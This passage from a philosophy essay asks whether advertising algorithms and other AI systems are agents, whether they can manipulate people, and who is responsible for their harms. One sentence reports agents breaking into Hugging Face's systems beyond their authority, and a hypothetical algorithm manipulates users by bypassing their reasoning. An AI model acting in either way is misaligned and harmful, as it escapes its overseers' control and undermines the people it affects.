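and if it sets off to the left, the chance is 0.30. If we now put the cheese on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should start going left. If we make the ice so slippery that it goes the wrong way three times out of four, it should set off left in order to end up on the right. A mouse that makes these changes is going right *because of* the cheese.

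Kenton and colleagues also have a test for what an agent cares about for its own sake, which is to cut the link between one thing and its consequences and see whether the agent still adapts. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop caring how slippery the ice is, which shows that it wanted its position only as a means. It would still care about the cheese even if getting it led to nothing further.

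By this method, clicks are an end for the advertising software but a means for the company that owns it. Suppose a permanent fault in the billing software meant that clicks earned nothing. The company would stop caring which advertisements people clicked on, but the advertising software would keep retraining and would change what it showed users if their tastes changed.

### Does the process that made it count?

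Kenton and colleagues' view of thermostats gives the defender more support. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent by their definition. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once engineers have frozen the trained system, it can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the training process could produce a new system adapted to that change. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

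For the thermostat, this comes close to the derivative-agency argument. It also conflicts with Butlin, who thinks a frozen system is still an agent because of how it learned. But the process that creates a system doesn't have to consist of people's intentions. When a reinforcement-learning system retrains in a changed game, the training algorithm adjusts the system, and an engineer may only have to start the training.

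Which parts of the advertising business we have to include depends on what changes.

| What changes | What adapts | Do people have to step in? |
|---|---|---|
| Users lose interest in running shoes | The predictor, after retraining, and with it the choice of advertisements | No |
| People start clicking by accident, so clicks no longer lead to sales | The objective, if the staff choose a new one | Yes |
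| A government objects to who sees job advertisements | The delivery system, if the company adds something like the VRS | Yes |

The software, including its retraining, is the agent with respect to users' tastes, but the agent has to include the company with respect to sales and the law. The defender is therefore right about the last two rows, but the derivative-agency argument has to hold for all three.

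A bacterium is in much the same position as the thermostat. If sugar became poisonous, *E. coli* would probably keep swimming towards it, and only natural selection could change that, over many generations. If needing correction from the process that made it means a thing's agency really belongs to that process, then the bacterium's agency belongs to natural selection, which isn't an agent.

Some newer AI systems also need less help than Kenton and colleagues' examples. An agent built on a language model can often change its plan mid-task, without being retrained, when it finds that a command no longer has the expected effect. Such a system can pass the test without its makers' help, at least for changes it can detect. But it may also change its behaviour for no good reason. Ward points out that language models can respond to irrelevant details in the wording of a request, which is a reason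 to check that a change in plan follows from a change in what the actions achieve.

### Whether an advertising algorithm can manipulate people

People often say that Facebook's algorithms manipulate them. If that were a loose way of saying that Facebook's staff manipulate them, it would be a good example of the metaphor in step 4. Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulative Machines*, consider three other ways to understand claims of this kind, about machines from Facebook's advertising algorithm to a future superintelligence:

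- On the conservative view, existing theories that define manipulation by the kind of influence it involves need only a slight change to cover machines.
- On the dismissive view, it doesn't matter much whether machines literally manipulate anyone, provided that describing them this way helps us make sense of our dealings with them.
- On the ameliorative view, we should change our concept of manipulation so that it makes better sense of what machines do.

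Pepp and colleagues tentatively favour the ameliorative view. They explain why for a general audience in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), using the example of an imaginary engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that users will find interesting. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, it shows Americans of all political views extreme right-wing videos that call for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others are horrified, but both groups keep watching. The engineer had no idea this would happen, so it is hard to say that the engineer was manipulating anyone.

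Most philosophers who write about manipulation think the manipulator must intend the target to do something. On that account, nobody in the story is a manipulator, since the algorithm doesn't seem to have intentions either. Pepp and colleagues therefore try leaving intention out and describing manipulation as influence that bypasses people's rational decision-making.

By itself, this covers too much. In their counterexample, a man called Daniel has been sober for three months since leaving a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed his reasoning but hasn't manipulated him. A patch of mud on the pavement can also make someone swerve before she has thought about it, without manipulating her.

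Pepp and colleagues add that behaviour bypassing people's reasoning counts as manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to do so. The effect of the stranger's face on Daniel doesn't explain why the face looks as it does, and the mud is on the pavement because it rained. But the algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than those people would have rationally chosen.

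The condition closely resembles Wright's account of function, on which a thing is there because of what it does, and has a similar weakness. Boorse's chlorine leak bypasses the scientist's decision-making by knocking him out, and the leak persists because he is unconscious, so it meets the condition without being a manipulator. Pepp and colleagues offer the condition only as necessary, so the leak doesn't refute them, but something more must distinguish the algorithm from the leak. The difference may be that the algorithm would try other videos if these stopped working, which is close to what Kenton and colleagues look for.

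Whether Facebook's real advertising system manipulates people depends partly on facts about its users. Someone who clicks on an umbrella advertisement because it is raining hasn't had her reasoning bypassed. If the system learned to show people loan advertisements late at night, because tired people click without thinking, it would meet the condition for manipulation even if nobody at Meta knew it was doing this.

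The Instagram case shows that "the algorithm manipulated them" can be true, or at least reasonable to say, when "the company manipulated them" is false, so the first statement can't be a metaphor for the second. But Pepp and colleagues favour changing the concept of manipulation, which allows that our present concept may not fit machines. Their account also deliberately leaves out intention, so an algorithm could manipulate people, in their sense, without having beliefs or desires. They hold that companies must take precautions before releasing such algorithms, so calling the algorithm the manipulator doesn't excuse its makers.

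### Agency in the whole arrangement

All these tests assume we know where a system ends, and look for agency inside it. Another view is that agency belongs to people and machines together, rather than to the machine alone. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom List discusses, thinks we should understand what AI systems do as collaborations in which humans initiate, supervise and manage the work. List replies that a system which acts only when prompted may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He adds that a drone that guards a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody defined in advance could reasonably count as taking the initiative.

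Timaite and Castelle borrow an account of distributed agency from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it to accomplish something, and anticipate how others will react. Accountability concerns how others respond, for example by praising or blaming the agent, or treating it as having rights and duties. Timaite and Castelle compare a person walking, a person driving, and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed. Flexibility and accountability are distributed differently in each case, which is why people argue about who should answer for a self-driving car's accidents.

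In Meta's advertising system, much of the flexibility lies in the software, which selects each advertisement and predicts how users will react. But regulators and advertisers take their complaints to the company. The defender can welcome this separation, because it means that the software doesn't have agency by itself. Opponents can reply that Meta doesn't have all of the agency either, since nobody there chooses the advertisements.

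Timaite and Castelle hold that whether a thing is an agent depends on the observer. They cite a study in which some users treated a chatbot as an agent and others didn't, and they think researchers should ask how such attributions come about. This is a good question, but attributions can be wrong. People have taken storms for the acts of angry beings, and their agreement didn't make storms agents. Bacteria swam towards food for billions of years before anyone existed to attribute agency to them or hold them to account. The view is more convincing about *accountable* agency, which may well need a community that can demand answers.

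Noller accepts one of the defender's main premises. He thinks that AI always gets its purposes from outside, from autonomous human beings, and therefore extends human agency. But the purposes also come from people other than the owners, because the texts and other records in the training data carry the intentions of the people who produced them.

But Noller also rejects the idea that AI is just a tool. He calls something intelligent if it realises a purpose, whether it sets that purpose itself ("autonomous intelligence") or gets it from something else ("heteronomous intelligence"). On this definition, a system that carries out somebody else's purpose can literally be intelligent. Noller doesn't say that such a system is an agent, and he thinks the question becomes less important once we look at how people and machines work together. But he gives no reason why an outside purpose should make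 talk of agency metaphorical when it doesn't make talk of intelligence metaphorical.

The relational view also makes it harder to argue, as in step 4, that the company is the real agent behind the software, because "Meta wants profit" then needs as much explanation as "the system wants clicks."

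## Agents that serve other people's ends, and who is responsible

Meta's founders and investors had their own reasons for setting it up too, yet most people find it natural to say that the company wants things. People and animals also spend much of their lives serving others' purposes. If that removed agency, they ought to lack it too.

### An employee, a sheepdog and an heir

Suppose a copywriter works for a firm that sells running shoes. She has no interest in shoes, but the owner wants more profit, so she spends the day testing headlines and replacing those that stop getting clicks. We would still say that she chooses the headlines, even though the goal is the owner's and she will forget about it the day she leaves.

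Unlike the advertising software, the employee has purposes of her own. She took the job for the salary, and she can refuse an instruction or resign. A defender of step 3 can therefore say that she pursues the owner's goal only as a means to her own, and that this is what makes her an agent.

The ability to refuse matters less here than it seems to. Dennett discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly said "I can do no other" when the authorities told him to renounce his criticism of the Church. According to List, Dennett considers this a free choice even if Luther couldn't have chosen differently. List himself thinks Luther could have recanted but wasn't prepared to abandon his values. On either reading, Luther acted. A conscript who faces a firing squad if he disobeys also acts when he digs a trench, though his lack of a real choice may excuse him.

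Chatbots also refuse some requests, but usually because their developers trained them to, as a barman refuses to serve a fifteen-year-old on his employer's orders. To refuse the developers themselves, a chatbot would need some purpose that could outweigh theirs. The copywriter can refuse because she has other purposes, so her power to refuse is not a separate difference between her and the software.

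A sheepdog is harder to reconcile with step 3. A guide dog is easy to recognize as an agent partly because it wants things no trainer taught it to want, such as its dinner. But a border collie wants to herd. Over many generations, shepherds bred collies to stare at, stalk and circle sheep as a hunting animal does, but without biting or killing them. Untrained young collies often try to herd ducks or children. The dog knows nothing about the shepherd's commercial reasons for wanting the flock in a pen. People gave the dog the goal of herding for their own benefit, but herding is also one of the things the dog most obviously wants.

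The dog does differ from the software in two ways. The first is only historical. Breeders redirected an instinct that dogs' ancestors already had, whereas engineers choose a system's objective from scratch. But if geneticists had built the urge to herd from nothing, the collie would run round the flock in the same way and with the same enthusiasm. The second difference is that the dog presumably enjoys its work, and there is no good reason to think that an advertising system enjoys anything. This may well be important, but it concerns what the dog feels, not whose purpose it serves.

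Suppose a couple has a child because they want an heir for their estate. Without that wish she would never have existed, and they choose her schools with the estate in mind. She may grow up to run it, sell it or pursue a life unrelated to it. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares the designers of AI systems to parents. Parents do much to shape who a person becomes, but an adult is a separate agent, and we don't normally hold her parents responsible for what she does.

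The analogy makes the software seem more independent of its makers than it is. Parents who have a daughter because they want an heir can't specify what she will want, but engineers do specify what a system's training rewards. A closer comparison is a person whose maker settled in advance what she would decide to do, and philosophers have invented several such people in their work on free will.

### People made to order

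In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, so its present state and the laws of nature fix everything that will happen. Diana works out which arrangement of atoms in a fertilised egg would lead to the event, and assembles that egg in a woman called Mary. The egg develops into Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks carefully about what to do, judges that a certain action would be best, and does it, which brings about the event as Diana planned. Diana hasn't interfered since she made the egg, and Ernie has as much self-control as anyone could have.

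Mele uses the story to set out an argument, though he doesn't commit himself to its conclusion:

1. Because of how Diana made him, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between Ernie's origin and that of any other person in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is morally responsible.

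Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) through four cases. In each, a man called Plum weighs his reasons and kills a woman called White for his own advantage.

- In the first, neuroscientists use a radio-like device to influence his brain, so that he reasons selfishly.
- In the second, they leave him alone as an adult but programmed his brain at the start of his life to make him reason in this way.
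- In the third, his family and community trained him to do so when he was a child.
- In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe, and nobody has manipulated him.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't to blame in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum isn't to blame in the fourth case either. Some opponents look for a difference that could. Others, such as Michael McKenna, start from the fourth case and argue that if an ordinary man in a deterministic universe can be responsible, then perhaps the manipulated Plum can be too.

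Both sides generally take it for granted that Ernie and Plum *act*. Pereboom needs Plum to have killed White, because the question is whether Plum is to blame for killing her. But in the original version of the first case, the scientists controlled Plum from moment to moment, and some critics objected that he was not acting at all. Pereboom later revised the case so that the scientists intervene less and Plum remains an agent. Continuous control might therefore leave no agent, as with a ventriloquist's dummy, but hardly anyone thinks that Diana removed Ernie's agency by planning his decision thirty years in advance.

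Engineers who choose an objective and then leave the advertising system to run are more like Diana than like the scientists with the device. Ernie's case can't show that software acts, because he has a human brain and the capacities that come with it. But it does show that a maker's plan doesn't prevent someone from acting if everything else that agency requires is present. Anyone who doubts that machines have minds can reject Dennett's robot example for that reason, but the objection doesn't apply to Ernie because he is human.

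Diana cared about only one event in Ernie's life, so some of his purposes may be original to him. She may have foreseen his love of jazz, for example, without intending it. But we can change the story so that she wanted every detail of his life to go as it does. Ernie would then have no purpose that she didn't intend, and he would still think matters over and act exactly as before. A defender of step 3 has to say that he is no longer an agent, although only Diana's wishes have changed.

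### Companies

Like software, and unlike Ernie, a company has no brain of its own. Its founders usually register it to make money, and everything it does depends on people. So we might read "Microsoft intends to increase profits" as shorthand for what its managers or shareholders intend.

List thinks the sentence is literally true. On the account of group agency he developed with Philip Pettit, a company can have its own beliefs and desires and act on them. He supports this with the same kind of argument he uses for AI systems, namely that economists and political scientists can't make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents. This argument doesn't apply to every group. Treating the pedestrians on a street as a single agent explains nothing, and workers on strike cooperate but still act as individuals.

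A company can also reach a decision that none of its members favours. Suppose three directors agree to launch a product only if it is legal, will sell and is ready.

| | Is it legal? | Will it sell? | Is it ready? | Should we launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

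If the board votes on the first three questions and follows the answers, the company will launch a product that every director thinks it should not launch. If the board votes only on the last question, the company will reject the product, although each condition for launching it has majority support. List refers to formal results showing that a group can't always form consistent views by taking the majority's view on each question. So in the first case, "the company has decided to launch" can't be shorthand for what the directors think about launching. But they did agree to the voting procedure, which may be enough to make them answerable for the result.

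Not everyone accepts that groups are agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) records the objection that a group has intentionality only in an "as-if" sense, either by analogy with a person or because somebody has declared, as the law often does, that we should treat it as having intentionality. Searle raised the same objection with his example of the thirsty lawn. If the objection succeeds, companies are not real agents because they have no minds, whatever their founders wanted. List also cites Kendy Hess, who argues that companies respond to reasons through mechanisms of their own, even though they can at first look like "puppets" in the hands of outside forces.

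The main difference between a company and an AI system is that a company has people inside it. List describes group agents as AI systems that run on social instead of electronic hardware, but he notes that a company can't act unless some of its members do, because their actions make up its actions. An AI system's designers only cause its behavior, and once it is running it may need little or no human input, so he suggests that AI systems could become more autonomous than companies. However, a company also benefits from its members' understanding. Someone who receives a cruel order may notice that it is cruel, while software may contain nothing that could notice this.

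### Who keeps the authority

The copywriter, the sheepdog and the company all have somebody who can give them new instructions. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026), who works at Wyrde AI, classifies agents by whether they have such a person, regardless of where their goals came from. Ferreira treats two questions separately.

The first question is whether a system is an agent at all. To be one, it must perceive its situation, have standing intentions, judge what matters, choose its behaviour within constraints, and revise what it does in response to feedback. The second question is what form its agency takes. An agent is *delegated* if someone holds an operative mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorisation to act on that person's behalf, and *autonomous* if nobody does.

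The second question depends on whether anyone keeps authority over how the agent pursues its goals, not on where the goals came from or who owns the machine. A so-called autonomous car is a delegated agent in this sense if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. But if a builder gives an agent its goals and keeps no authority over how it pursues them, the agent is autonomous from the start, even if somebody owns it and can switch it off.

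Meta keeps authority over its advertising system, so on this scheme the system is at most a delegated agent. It may not be an agent at all, because it is doubtful whether estimating clicks amounts to appraising what matters. If it isn't an agent, Ferreira would class it as a delegated system, like a thermostat that someone has set. Dennett's robot is harder to place because its owner gave it a mandate but can't revoke that mandate while asleep. If the owner died in the capsule and the robot kept protecting the capsule, the robot would presumably be autonomous, even though its goals hadn't changed.

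The robot's change of status shows that autonomy in this sense is a poor guide to what a system can do. A company could make its software autonomous by signing away its authority, without changing a line of code. This sense of autonomy is therefore less useful for deciding whether the software acts than for deciding who should answer for it. For Ferreira, whoever holds the mandate is responsible, and if no one holds it, the current owner is. On this view, OpenAI was responsible for the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, because they were exceeding authority that OpenAI had given them.

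Ferreira's distinction also captures a correct point in the derivative-agency argument: the advertising system is not its own master, because Meta can redirect it whenever it likes. But the copywriter's employer can redirect her too, at least during working hours. Ferreira's paper is purely theoretical, and formal authority may give little actual control if a system works faster than anyone can supervise it.

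### The responsibility gap

In a 2004 article, "The responsibility gap", the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. We usually blame a machine's manufacturer or operator for what it does. Matthias held that this is fair only if they had enough control over the machine, and that they can't control what they can't predict. Popa lists the changes that, in his view, take this control away:

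- Programmers create "software organisms" whose exact code they don't know and can't check for errors.
- The machine's surroundings come to determine its behaviour more than its initial state does.
- Programming, training and operation blur into one another.
- Nobody can supervise every operation.

Society could stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or it could accept the gap.

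His argument depends on prediction, not purposes, so a machine could serve its owner's ends perfectly and still create a gap. Popa replies that the gap appears only if we try to understand a machine by following each of its operations and leave out the human goals it serves. She thinks we should judge what went wrong by asking what people built the machine to do and which other norms it had to respect.

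Popa applies this to two of Matthias's examples. In the first, a Mars rover that has learned its own ways of exploring falls into a hole. Matthias would trace the fall to what the rover learned. Popa says the fall defeats the rover's purpose of exploring, so the engineers should have planned for it, perhaps by adding sensors or a second machine to help the first one out. She expects the team would accept responsibility. In the second example, a toy robot learns to run around a flat and injures a child by colliding with them. Running around fits the robot's purpose of entertaining, but the robot has broken a different norm, that entertainment should not put children at risk. Its makers should have tested for that risk and built in a safety protocol.

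Popa's account explains well why these are failures and who should put them right, but it is less clear that it identifies anyone to blame for the first accident. She concedes that designers may not anticipate the rover's fall until it has happened, and she agrees with Matthias that we shouldn't blame people for what they couldn't fully control. When a team accepts responsibility for a lost rover, it may only be promising to build a better one. Suppose the toy's makers tested it carefully for a year and it still learned to run into children. We would know that something went wrong, because the toy was meant to be safe, but not that anyone was careless.

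Popa would share the responsibility among designers and the institutions that approve such machines. Sharing has problems of its own, as Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, bring out. One of their examples is a system that Amazon developed to rate job applicants. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and Amazon eventually abandoned it. Fritz and colleagues count eight candidates for responsibility when a system like this harms people:

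- the system itself
- the users, who may have to work with a system they don't understand
- the managers who adopted it
- the organisation
- the data scientists who trained it
- the people who supplied the training data, often without knowing it
- the software engineers
- the developers of the general-purpose algorithm

Most of the people on the list have some excuse. The engineers couldn't foresee what the system would learn, and the data scientists made no decisions about individual applicants.

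List doesn't think unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer. That seems right, because a firm that releases a machine it can't predict has chosen to take a risk. But he still thinks there can be gaps in responsibility, and he points out that they existed before AI. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the company sloppy from top to bottom, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Each person's share of the blame was small, and even combined, the shares seemed too small for what had happened.

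List would hold a company itself responsible, as well as its members. He tentatively suggests that an AI system capable of moral reasoning could one day be responsible too. Meanwhile, he would let regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made it a moral agent or someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the first condition is too demanding for present technology and that there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It also argues that agreements to transfer liability fill the responsibility gap only if we have independent grounds for holding a group responsible.

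### Whether calling it an agent excuses the owner

Fritz and colleagues would instead keep the words "agent" and "agency" for human beings, so that talk of what the software did can't obscure what people did. Rehak and others similarly worry that such talk can obscure what companies do.

Reserving the word "agent" for humans removes one name from the list of eight, but doesn't help us choose among the other seven. It could even give a company a new excuse. List uses Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a responsibility gap requires something that at least minimally acts. If the software doesn't act at all, its owner can describe the harm as an accident, like storm damage.

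The law has long held people responsible for what other agents do. A legal "agent" is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that neither has to be human. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist on his round, his employer will generally have to pay, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The law can hold the employer liable without denying that the driver is an agent. Under European Union (EU) competition law, the European Commission can also fine a parent company for a cartel that its wholly owned subsidiary joined, unless the parent shows that it did not actually control the subsidiary's conduct.

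Parent companies also give the worry some support. In most other areas of law, a parent is treated as an ordinary shareholder and can lose only what it invested. A company can therefore place a risky business in a subsidiary with few assets and leave the victims to sue the subsidiary. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that giving AI systems a similar shield would make this problem worse and spread responsibility too thinly. It adds that we can ultimately trace a company's decisions to human beings, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its creators. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) cites Migle Laukyte's view that lawmakers made a mistake when they gave companies rights meant for individual people, and would repeat it if they gave those rights to artificial agents.

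These are good objections to making an AI system a separate legal person, but that would take an act of law, and describing the system as an agent does not make it a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that no AI system has legal personality so far, and that the present approach is to trace what such systems do back to people or companies. This approach is appealing because software cannot be imprisoned.

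In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket, but it linked to a page that said they couldn't claim after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

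The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't have to consider what sort of thing the chatbot was. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. But the airline would very probably also have had to pay if a clerk at an airport desk had given Moffatt the wrong advice, and the clerk would certainly have been an agent.

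New EU rules also make companies liable for software, whether or not it counts as an agent. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone who suffers harm must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after its release. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

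This would help the family with the toy robot a good deal, because they could claim for the child's injury even if the makers had tested the toy for a year. But a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover a lost airfare, and discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so someone who never saw an advertisement for a lumber job would have to rely on other laws.

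A careful toymaker might also owe the family compensation without deserving blame for the harm. In that case, the directive would have closed the gap in liability but not Matthias's gap in moral responsibility.

Whether a system is an agent doesn't settle its moral status either, meaning whether we can wrong it or owe it anything for its own sake. Symons and Abumusab (2024) argue in *Social Agency for Artifacts* that an artefact can have some agency without the moral standing of an adult human. Companies are an example if List is right about them, since shareholders can wind up a company without wronging it in the way they would wrong a person by killing them. A newborn baby is the reverse case, because it can do very little but matters a great deal. List thinks that an AI system with conscious experiences might have a claim to stronger moral status, though he regards that prospect as very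 hypothetical. Its claim would rest on what it could feel, and would be no weaker if a company had built it to serve the company's own ends.
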